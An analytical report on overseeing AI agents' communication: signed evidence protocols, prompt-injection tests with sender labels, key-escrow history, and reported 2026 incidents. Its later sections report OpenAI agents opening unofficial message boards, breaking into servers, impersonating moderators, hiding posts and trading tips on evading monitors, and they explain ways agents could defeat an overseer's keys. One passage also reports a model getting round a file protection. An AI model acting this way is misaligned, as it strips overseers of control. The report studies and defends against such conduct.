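*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, in which an agent attaches evidence to its claims. Suppose a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81 and says that Alice, an employee, has approved it. An ordinary signature would show only that the customer-service agent said Alice had approved the refund.

Under Ghosh's protocol, a separate service called the signer holds the signing keys instead of the agents, and keeps a log that agents can't write to. An agent's tool calls go first to the signer, which records each one and decides whether to allow it. Important calls then run on a separate executor, which reports the result directly to the signer. The signer also records Alice's approval. When the agent sends its request, it attaches the relevant records, and the signer signs the whole message.

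The recipient needs to know that a record really is in the log, without having to download the log. The signer therefore arranges the records in a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until one is left. With four records, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and a hash function H, the final hash is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The signer signs the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the agent sends the record with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The recipient computes h₃ from the record, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records needs 20 hashes.

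The recipient's software then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven only if someone other than the agent wrote the record that supports it. A claim supported only by the agent's own report of what it did is unproven. If the records contradict a claim, it has failed, and the software rejects the whole message.

Genuine records can still mislead. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could name a harmless file request "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve it. The protocol therefore lets the agent assert that the approval covers the current request, and the software checks that assertion. An agent could also run its tests with a command that reports success even when they fail. The protocol doesn't accept such commands as evidence, but it has no way to check whether the tests were worth running.

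Grants limit what the agent may ask for. Alice might approve a one-hour grant for refunds of up to $200 on order 81. If she allows it, the agent can pass the grant on but can't widen it, a restriction that Pidlisnyi's agent passports also have. The recipient's software checks the whole chain of grants, so a request for a $500 refund fails however persuasive the injected message is.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs in which agents' tools fetched web pages, wrote files, ran tests and asked people for approval. Of these, 712 contained a lie, such as a false claim, a forged record or an expired grant. A recipient that checked only the signature accepted 643 of the lies. A recipient that combined the checks of three existing protocols, including AP2, accepted 365. Ghosh's protocol rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

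All 10 relied on out-of-date evidence. In five cases, the tests had passed earlier but now failed because someone had since changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited an outdated version of a file. The protocol proves that something happened, but it doesn't prove that the evidence is still current. A recipient can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence.

The protocol also rejected two of the 83 honest messages. In both, the agent correctly said that it had contacted a website, but the site had returned a "page not found" error, which the log recorded as a failure.

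Ghosh designed the protocol, the false claims and both programs that checked the messages, and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running them. The benchmark still exposed flaws in an earlier draft of the protocol, which had accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request. The benchmark doesn't measure how a recipient's model handles an unproven claim, which the model might accept anyway.

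The protocol might not have saved the $8,000. The log could prove that the browsing agent had visited the supplier's website, but not that the account on the page belonged to the supplier. A grant would have stopped the payment if it named the right account, but not if it only limited the amount. The design also depends on a central key, like the one Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft. Anyone with the signer's key could forge the messages, the records and Alice's approval.

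### How models respond to sender labels

Once software has verified a sender, it still has to pass the sender's identity to the model, usually in a label beside the message. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested how much such labels affect a model's behaviour. An attacking agent used the Agent2Agent protocol to send a target agent a request to install a tool, which would send a secret file to the attacker. The targets combined three agent programs (OpenClaw, Hermes and Anthropic's Claude Code) with five Chinese models, and Han made 20 attempts on each combination in each condition.

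A weak label stated only that the message had come through the protocol. A strong label warned that it came from a remote agent, was untrusted, and might contain instructions that the model should not follow. The model's standing instructions repeated the warning. In some runs the attacker added a line to the message claiming that it came directly from the user. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse, averaged over the five models:

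| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label and false user line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped a lot, but a single false line undid most of the benefit on Claude Code and about half of it on Hermes. The small drop on OpenClaw could be due to chance. Han ran the attempts without labels at a different time from the rest, which may exaggerate the effect of labelling. When Han compared no label with the weak label on a single day, the differences were only 10 and 17 percentage points and could also be due to chance.

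The agent's memory mattered more than the label. In a further test, one of the models failed to refuse harmful requests 40 per cent of the time when it had no relevant memory, 81 per cent when its memory recorded that a similar task had succeeded, and 6 per cent when its memory recorded a failure. An agent that has accepted one harmful request may therefore be more likely to accept the next, whatever the label.

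Strong labels can also block legitimate work. Han asked agents to register a harmless calculator tool. On Claude Code, the strong label cut the completion rate from 100 per cent to zero with the model GLM-5.3, and from 95 to 15 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. MiniMax-M3 still completed every task, but in several runs it got around a file protection to do so. On OpenClaw, the label didn't stop any of the tasks.

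Han's claim that these results don't extend to signed messages, because a verified source would rule out the forgery, is only partly right. The attacker already had valid credentials, and the false claim was in the text of the message. A signature would have shown that a remote agent sent the message, but the model would still have read the line about the user. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models often relied on how a text sounded rather than on its tag, which suggests that some models would still have believed the line.

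### Whether code or the model should check

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on the same decisions. Of 61 decisions that broke the user's requirements, software caught 79 per cent and a language model with the same information caught 59 per cent. On 28 decisions that met the requirements, the software's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower. The comparison covers only Qwen3-8B, because the other models made too few mistakes. A stronger model would probably check more accurately.

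The case for having code check signatures doesn't depend on how good the model is. Code can check a signature exactly, every time, in about a millisecond. Ghosh tested two verification programs that shared no code, and they gave the same verdict on all 926 messages. A model may skip the check, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July when it ran a script because the message looked signed. Even a model that does the check must read the message first, and by then an injected instruction may have affected it.

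The evidence therefore favours checking messages in software before the model reads them. Ghosh suggests that the software should also label which claims are proven and which are only asserted by the sender. The model may ignore these labels, as Han's results show, so software also has to limit what the model can do. In the invoice case, the software could block payments to any account that isn't already on file.

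Code can apply only rules that someone has written, and much of what agents read has no signature to check. In the six-agent study, signing had no effect on hidden instructions in tool output, but filtering reduced their success rate from 43 to 9.5 per cent. The filter included a small trained classifier, which wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless text. A model may also detect an odd request that breaks no rule, for example when a supplier changes banks the day before a large payment. It can then ask a person to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the website.

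## What past key escrow schemes show

Software can check what agents tell one another only if it can read their messages, so overseeing encrypted traffic requires either a key or a copy of the text. Anyone who steals either can read the messages too. Governments that wanted guaranteed access to encrypted calls faced the same problem, and critics argued that this access would create a worse weakness than the one it fixed.

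### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts how the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that police could decrypt, and how the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. This alternative, the Clipper chip, was announced in April 1993. The government agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Companies could also export products with key escrow freely, whereas other strong encryption needed an arms licence.

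Each chip had its own 80-bit "unit key", and two federal agencies each held a share of it. To recover the key, investigators combined the shares with an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. With four bits instead of 80:

0110 (first agency) ⊕ 1011 (second agency) = 1101 (unit key)

As with Shamir's secret sharing, one share alone gives no information about the key.

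The two phones agreed on a new session key for every call. The sending chip then produced a 128-bit law enforcement access field containing the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted this field with a "family key" shared by all the chips that could communicate with one another.

To listen to a call, police would record it along with its access field, decrypt the field with the family key to get the serial number, and send that number to both agencies. They would combine the agencies' shares to get the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and decrypt the call with the session key. The same unit key would decrypt the session key for any other call from that phone, so the police had to be trusted to stop when their warrant ran out.

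### How Blaze matched the checksum

A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid access field. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum and couldn't verify that the field contained the real session key.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, tested this safeguard on a prototype encryption card that the NSA had given him. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random strings on their own card until it accepted one. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, which gives an average of:

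65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

With 60 cards working in parallel, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The recipient's card would accept the string and decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find random bits in place of the serial number and session key.

Two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps had an even easier method. The recipient's card could generate a valid field and feed it back to itself, so the sender didn't have to send one.

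NIST (1994) replied that the scheme had met its basic objective, which was to secure communication while still allowing lawful wiretaps. That was reasonable for telephone calls, since few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection. It was less convincing for email and stored files, where Blaze thought the delay might be acceptable. The flaw only allowed users to hide their own messages from the police, and didn't let outsiders read anyone's messages.

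A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years, but the field had no spare room. Blaze suggested making room by leaving out 16 bits of the session key, which police could then find by trial and error. Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* describes attacks on Clipper and several other escrow systems. AT&T remained the only company to build a full product around the Clipper chip.

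An operator that adds an overseer as an extra recipient of agents' messages has a better defence against this kind of evasion than Clipper had, because the recipient's software can detect a false copy of the message key. The operator also controls the machines that run its agents, while Clipper depended on hardware held by the people it was meant to expose.

### The case against guaranteed access

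In a report on key recovery first published in 1997, Abelson and colleagues argued that the problem was not limited to Clipper's design. Any system that gives police quick and secret access needs one or more very sensitive keys that stay available for years. A thief, a corrupt employee or a government acting for its own country's companies could misuse these keys. Secrecy also removes the best safeguard against misuse, because the owner of the messages has the most reason to object but never learns that someone has opened them.

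Scale made key escrow riskier. The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and the proposed rules gave a recovery centre two hours to answer a request at any time of day. In that time, its staff would have to verify the officer and the court order, find the right key and send it securely. If they identified officers by electronic signature, someone who stole an officer's signing key could use it to request many other people's keys. Splitting keys between agencies reduced the risk from a theft at one of them, but it at least doubled the cost and made the system that reassembled the keys a new target.

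The report also warned about the loss of forward secrecy, the property that stealing a key today doesn't expose earlier conversations. Two phones can achieve it by making a new key for each call and destroying it afterwards. A recovery system has to keep the means of decrypting the call, which can then leak.

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) returned to the subject when US and British leaders again asked for access. By then many more services had forward secrecy, which relies on discarding temporary keys after use, so requiring services to keep keys would have removed more protection. Many also used authenticated encryption, in which a single temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. An overseer with that key can forge messages as well as read them. The paper also asked which governments would get access to a service used in many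 countries, and whether German companies would accept a system that the US government could read.

Governments answered that investigators were losing evidence that courts had authorized them to see. David Cameron, then the British prime minister, argued that no means of communication should be beyond the reach of a warrant. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said the bureau wanted a "front door" governed by clear law. He acknowledged that attackers would exploit any weakness, but thought it safer to design access into a system than to improvise it later.

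The critics had some evidence that officials overstated how much surveillance they would lose. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years at most 40 per cent of wiretaps, and perhaps none, would be intelligible. This didn't happen, and Abelson and colleagues argue that police surveillance was much more effective by 2015. But encryption could still block an important investigation, even though the forecast about wiretaps in general was wrong. The critics make a stronger case about the risks of access than about its benefits, which the 1997 report was not meant to measure.

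Comey's argument for planning ahead has some merit, but he never published a design that others could test. The 2015 paper gives a way to estimate the harm such a design could cause. If police need to look back a year, a thief who gets their key can read a year of messages. The harm from a stolen key therefore depends partly on how long the overseer keeps the ability to decrypt.

### What Salt Typhoon showed

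In 2024 investigators found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into US telephone companies. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine large providers, including Verizon and AT&T. US law requires such companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so each has a system for that purpose.

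The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have confirmed that the intruders stole customers' call records, obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. The wiretap systems were therefore a source of stolen data, or at least closely connected to one.

Some commentators went further and concluded that the intruders had got in through the wiretap systems. An unnamed senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said that this was not necessarily so. At two of the companies, the intruders were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. The public statements also don't establish whether the intruders used that system to obtain the politicians' communications.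 Journalists have linked the two, but the FBI and CISA list the losses separately.

The networks had many other weaknesses. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and then withheld for four years found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them, according to Gallagher. Many of the breached systems also lacked adequate logs. Salt Typhoon is therefore weak evidence that guaranteed access causes break-ins, but better evidence that intruders will look for the access system once they are inside, and that this system is only as safe as the network around it.

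An earlier case in Greece is stronger evidence. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful-access function of a Vodafone switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. Abelson and colleagues also report that the NSA tested telephone switches built for wiretapping and found security problems in every one.

The overseer's own records are also a target. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance. It has confirmed that someone got in through a third party and that it considers the breach a "major incident". Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that, according to unnamed sources, the breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency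 network following February incident* adds that the third party was reportedly an internet provider that supplied the bureau. Chinese involvement is suspected but unconfirmed.

The affected system recorded who contacted whom, but not what they said. Even so, a foreign spy service could use it to learn which of its people the FBI was watching. An overseer's list of the AI agents it suspects would be similarly useful to those agents.

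Companies had a firm duty to provide wiretap access, but the rules on protecting that access remain unsettled. According to the privacy group EPIC (2025), the US communications regulator ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law requires companies to secure the data. The regulator later reversed its post-breach safeguards, and in September 2026 senators proposed voluntary standards instead, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

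### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple normally holds keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can open them in response to a warrant. A customer who turns on Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read the backups. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to these backups too, including those of users in other countries.

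Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September that applied only to British users.

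Apple avoided weakening the feature for the rest of the world by withdrawing it in Britain. But law-abiding people there lost a protection against anyone who might break into Apple's systems, while criminals could still encrypt files with other software before storing them. An AI company required to provide access to its customers' agents might similarly stop letting customers hold their own keys.

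### Organisations that read their own traffic

A company that monitors its own agents has more in common with a bank that monitors its own servers than with a government that taps telephones. Abelson and colleagues distinguished business key recovery from government access in 1997. When a business needs to recover a key, the process usually involves a few people who know each other. The business can tell the key's user, and it can destroy the key when the data is no longer needed.

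Banks and standards bodies have argued over this kind of access to traffic protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites and between many companies' servers. In older versions, the client could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term public key. A bank could therefore copy the server's private key to its monitoring tools, record traffic inside its data centre and decrypt it to look for fraud or the cause of a failure.

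TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, removed that method to provide forward secrecy. The client and server normally make new Diffie–Hellman keys for each connection, and the server uses its long-term key only to sign, so a copy of the long-term key no longer decrypts recorded traffic.

In 2016 a group representing large US financial firms asked the IETF to keep the older method. When that failed, several engineers proposed that servers inside a data centre could reuse one Diffie–Hellman key and share it with monitoring tools. One of them, Matthew Green, had also co-written *Keys under doormats*. Opponents objected that nothing would confine the technique to data centres, since a client can't tell from a single connection whether anyone else has the server's key. A later proposal required the client's agreement, but the IETF didn't adopt it either.

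ETSI, a European standards body, published its own variant with a reusable key in October 2018. The small numbers used earlier to explain SAGA, with the prime 23 and the base 5, show how it works. Suppose that the server's private key is always 6, and that two clients send the public keys 19 and 21. The secrets for the two connections are:

19⁶ mod 23 = 2

21⁶ mod 23 = 18

The secrets differ, but a monitoring tool that has the number 6 can calculate both from values sent over the network. Anyone who steals the number can do the same, even for connections recorded long before the theft. In 2019 the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the ETSI variant because it lacked forward secrecy for each connection.

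NIST later addressed the problem in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a guide for organisations that control the servers they want to monitor. In one approach, a server reuses a Diffie–Hellman key for a limited period before the organisation replaces it. In another, the server makes a new key for every connection and sends a copy of the resulting session key to a protected store. The organisation can also put a machine between the client and the server to decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt the traffic.

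The IETF had to consider what governments and criminals might do with a protocol the whole internet uses, while NIST was advising organisations about their own machines, where the same access exposes fewer people. Even there, a monitoring tool with a session key can alter messages as well as read them, so an operator that monitors its agents this way should also have them sign each message.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

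The table compares the two precedents with two arrangements of agents.

| | Clipper | A company's internal TLS traffic | One operator's agents | Agents with different owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the two ends | The two callers | The company | The operator | A different owner at each end |
| Whose privacy is at stake | The callers' | Customers' and staff's | Customers' and staff's | The same people's, and each owner's trade secrets |
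| Keys an overseer needs | One for each phone | From one for a group of servers to one for each connection | None, if it copies the text at either end | None for an owner; at least one for an outsider |
| Whether the watched party can attack the key store | Unlikely | Only if an intruder controls a server | Yes, if it is on a network the agents can reach | Yes, for the same reason |

Governments wanted escrow because they controlled neither end of a call. An operator that runs both agents can log their messages at either end, so it can give every connection forward secrecy and still have a complete record. Opponents of the banks' request similarly argued that companies could collect what they needed at their own servers. The banks answered that this was costly and unreliable across thousands of machines, some of them too old to change. Logging should be easier for an operator that starts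 all its agents from the same software.

The operator's customers have less protection than the operator. If an agent handles a patient's records, the patient may not know that an overseer can read them, and so can't object to misuse. The operator can give customers some protection by telling them about the access and showing them when someone has opened their data.

The comparison with Clipper is much closer when the agents have different owners. An outside overseer that could read all traffic between companies' agents would need keys or copies from every company, staff to handle requests from many authorities, and the trust of foreign governments. The 1997 and 2015 objections about scale and jurisdiction would apply almost unchanged. They are much weaker against a rule that each owner keep its own records and hand them over under a court order.

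How many messages one theft exposes depends on how often the overseer changes its key and how long it keeps the old ones. Suppose an operator's agents send 10 million messages a day, and the operator encrypts its saved copies with the overseer's public key. If the overseer uses one key for a year, a thief who takes it at the end can read 3.65 billion messages. If the overseer uses a new key each day and destroys each one after a week, the thief can read about 70 million. But then the overseer can't investigate anything older than a week, and OpenAI took longer than that to notice suspicious activity in July 2026.

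Agents are a harder case than either precedent because they can attack the key store themselves. Few telephone users could have broken into the agencies that held Clipper's keys, and a bank's servers don't evade its monitoring unless someone has taken control of them. In July, however, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials on the company's own systems.

An operator can greatly reduce this danger by keeping the overseer's private key on a machine with no network connection. Abelson and colleagues thought this was impractical for police, who wanted answers within hours from a system that served thousands of agencies. An operator whose gateway checks messages as they arrive needs the offline key only for later investigations. Agents that took over the gateway could then read new messages, but not the archive.

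The agents might still replace the overseer's public key with one of their own, which would fill the archive with records the overseer couldn't open. This is the same trick as Blaze's false access field. The overseer can detect it by regularly trying to decrypt a random sample of records on the offline machine. If agents had spoiled 10 per cent of a day's records, the chance that a sample of 20 would miss them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With a sample of 50, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

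Access to the archive also doesn't guarantee that the overseer can read everything agents tell one another. In a footnote, Abelson and colleagues pointed out that two parties can use their authentication keys to agree on an encryption key. One agent could sign a Diffie–Hellman public key and send it to another as an ordinary message, and the other could reply in the same way. The overseer could read both messages but couldn't calculate the encryption key from them, so it couldn't decrypt what the agents said next.

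## Whether agents stay within the channels they are given

Agents can avoid an overseer without hiding anything in the official channel if they can find another one. Even if the coordinator's key is safe and all its signed orders are on record, it could still discuss the database with the worker on a public website. OpenAI's agents set up unofficial channels at least three times between May and July 2026, twice on a package server and once on an old wiki.

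### The board that came back

Agents started the first message board using a shared Artifactory login that OpenAI had given them to install software. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file used this login to leave a note asking others to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and leave their own. Because the agents shared one login, no one could tell from it which of them had written a note.

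After agents took over the server and crashed it, OpenAI brought a rebuilt copy online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It also removed the shared login from new research tasks. Agents posted the first message on a new board at 16:01 on 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they used requests that needed no login. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

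OpenAI rebuilt the server to fix a security problem, and this cleared the board as a side effect. Because OpenAI wasn't trying to stop the agents from talking, the quick return is weaker evidence of determination than it seems. But the agents that started the second board came from a model that had trained while the first board existed, so they may have learned to look for a board.

The agents also had a reason to seek help. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board.

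### Unauthorised communication in training

OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. Its monitors looked for unauthorised communication in the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

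The overall rate of unauthorised communication can stay the same while serious cases become more common, if serious cases start out rare. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 attempts involve unauthorised communication throughout the run. Serious cases could rise tenfold, from 2 to 20, while minor ones fall from 98 to 80. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

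Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found the note, realised that other agents were present, and used the same system to reply. In an example OpenAI invented, an agent puts the text `agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?` in a web address that appears on a shared index page.

OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, where working together is useful, and that training then reinforced it. If OpenAI is right, teaching agents to use an official channel can also make them more likely to create unofficial ones.

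The published figures cover only one run, and the monitors could easily miss an agent that didn't write down what it was doing. This may become a bigger problem, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

Some evidence comes from other models too. *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested 12 models in a bluffing game and a shared-resource management game. The researchers offered the agents secret tools for colluding, and agents used them when this gave an advantage, even if the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. Because the researchers supplied the tools, the experiment shows that agents were willing to collude, but not that they would have found a channel themselves.

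### Posts on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers think that these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated.

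The agents were answering sets of questions, usually five, by searching the web under time limits. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, and later questions could have limits as short as 65 seconds. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but some old sites accept edits sent as ordinary page requests. On 24 May agents made their first successful edit to DseWiki, and they began by posting useful links. From 16 June they messaged one another directly and pooled their answers.

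The account names were weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Roughly half referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26, according to Fortune (2026), but anyone could have chosen such a name. Visits from internet addresses related to OpenAI were better evidence. The first came on 21 June, and the agents stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the board and probably intervened. If so, some of its staff knew about an outside board before the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

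OpenAI has since confirmed its role, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This settles who ran the agents on DseWiki, which the posts alone could not.

The number of agents that took part is less clear. The published dataset contains 3,103 names, according to TechSpot, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a figure of 3,700. An agent could also have used several names or shared one with others.

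According to collusion.wiki, agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, who could delete their posts. Ars Technica reports that some posts discussed ways to do it. The documented impersonation on the July board was an accident between agents, but sharing methods for impersonating moderators is much harder to explain as a mix-up.

The agents also tried to keep their posts from being deleted. On 19 June an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so it would last longer. Fortune reports that agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Investigators found little sign of this in July, so the wiki is the better evidence that some of OpenAI's agents worked against human oversight of their communication. But the researchers had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, which would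 have been much better evidence of their motives. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or being tested.

The number of sites involved is uncertain too. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, all of whom found more than 10 further sites. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Many looked for text that appeared on the German wiki at about the same time, or for the same usernames and obscure questions. Some traced posts to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too.

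Identical text from the same period is fairly good evidence of a link, because it predates the researchers' published findings. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of one volunteer group's finds were only a handful of posts, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

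### Isolation

Two agents can communicate through any system that one of them can change and the other can read. To isolate them, an operator has to find and close every such system, including ones that seem to be read-only.

On 20 July OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. It now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk agents can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except that some are allowed to use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. This exception needs care because in May agents used OpenAI's earlier service of this kind to write to Hugging Face.

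OpenAI gives no figures for how well the new controls prevent agents from communicating. It is using its own models to attack the controls, which should reveal some gaps before other agents find them.

Isolation suits agents that have no reason to work together, like those in the July evaluation. It is much less practical for the coordinator and the worker, which have to exchange messages and may both need the company's files. If they can also reach the internet, they could message each other outside the channels they are given, through a public wiki or a service such as AgentDM, whose operator says it doesn't inspect messages.

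Since some channel will probably remain, OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested the monitor on past events, after it had learned what to look for.

### Training agents to distrust unofficial instructions

An agent that finds an unofficial board can still refuse to follow orders posted there. In July, one agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" A valid signature would not have made the GO legitimate, because the second agent had no authority to permit the attack.

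OpenAI says it is building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also wants agents to stay within their original task when other agents try to persuade them to do something else, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. Some agents in July already behaved this way. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face, judged it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

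The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* contains the first results. In one test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without a working internet connection and planted a simulated message board where they would find it. Posts on the board urged them to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. OpenAI also checked whether agents working on difficult ExploitGym tasks thought about contacting other agents.

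| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about other agents and how to contact them, on ExploitGym | 43% | Under 4% |
| Found the planted board | At least 97.5% | At least 97.5% |
| Interacted with the board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

These are large improvements, although Astra still used the board in more than a quarter of cases. The tests don't show how much of the change came from training on communication between agents, because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. The comparison is also with a model that powered few of the agents in the July incident. The card gives no results on these tests for the internal model that powered the rest.

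Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work, its reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI says its measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, though it had noticed such contact in internal testing.

Clear rules also help. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Operators should therefore tell agents which channels they may use, though this experiment didn't test communication between agents.

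In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects agents to find more ways to communicate as they become more capable. Astra's results show that a more capable model can be less inclined to try. But a model that rarely tries may still succeed when it does, and in July one agent's request for help was enough to start a board that about 1,200 agents used.

### A monitored board for stuck agents

Another proposal is to give stuck agents a board where they may ask for help while people watch. Both boards on Artifactory began with such a request, so a permitted board might meet some of the need. The operator could give each agent a key and have software reject unsigned posts, which would prevent the confusion over names that led agents to invent their own signing scheme in July.

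Moltchat Agent Commons' *The 2026 wiki swarm*, a page on an anonymous site that offers agents an open board, similarly argues that agents will use any public page they can edit, and that it is better to make this use open to inspection. It also attributes the wiki agents' evasive page names to the deletion of their posts. That fits the backup page named ZZZ, but it doesn't explain why the agents were sharing answers. The Moltchat page reports no results, and there are no known tests of a monitored board for stuck agents.

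Agents that want to cheat would have little use for such a board. The July agents that were trying to fool the scoring system, for example, would have had good reason to keep a second board that nobody watched. A board would also spoil any evaluation meant to measure what one agent can do alone. If training with an official tool did teach OpenAI's agents to improvise channels, a board might strengthen that habit.

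When a task is impossible, it would be simpler to let the agent report the problem to a person and stop. OpenAI is training its models to do this by rewarding them for it. The agent can then end the task without being given a way to address other agents.

### Consequences for who holds the keys

Rules about keys can make an official channel trustworthy, but they can't stop agents from using other channels. An operator that issues the keys comes closest to stopping them, because it can make every shared system require a separate credential from each agent. If OpenAI had done this in May, it could have traced each note on the first board to an agent and cut that agent off. The second board shows the limit of this approach, since agents need only one server that accepts requests without a login to get around it.

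Keys that only the agent holds do nothing to keep it in the official channel. Agents can also make new keys wherever they meet, as they did in July. A company that keeps sole control of its agent's key can still protect its suppliers by telling them that only signed orders are binding, whatever the agent says elsewhere.

The people who run DseWiki had to clean up after agents without knowing for certain whose they were. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not been in touch. A registry could have helped identify the agents' owners, but a 25-year-old wiki doesn't check agents' credentials, and agents trying to avoid attention wouldn't present them. Expelling an agent from a registry cuts it off only from systems that consult the registry.

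The case for reading all traffic weakens most, because an overseer can have a complete record of the official channel and still miss the plan. The wiki posts were open to anyone, yet outside researchers didn't find them until late August, about two months after the agents had stopped. Even within the official channel, hidden messages can go undetected by someone who reads the whole conversation, according to theoretical work.

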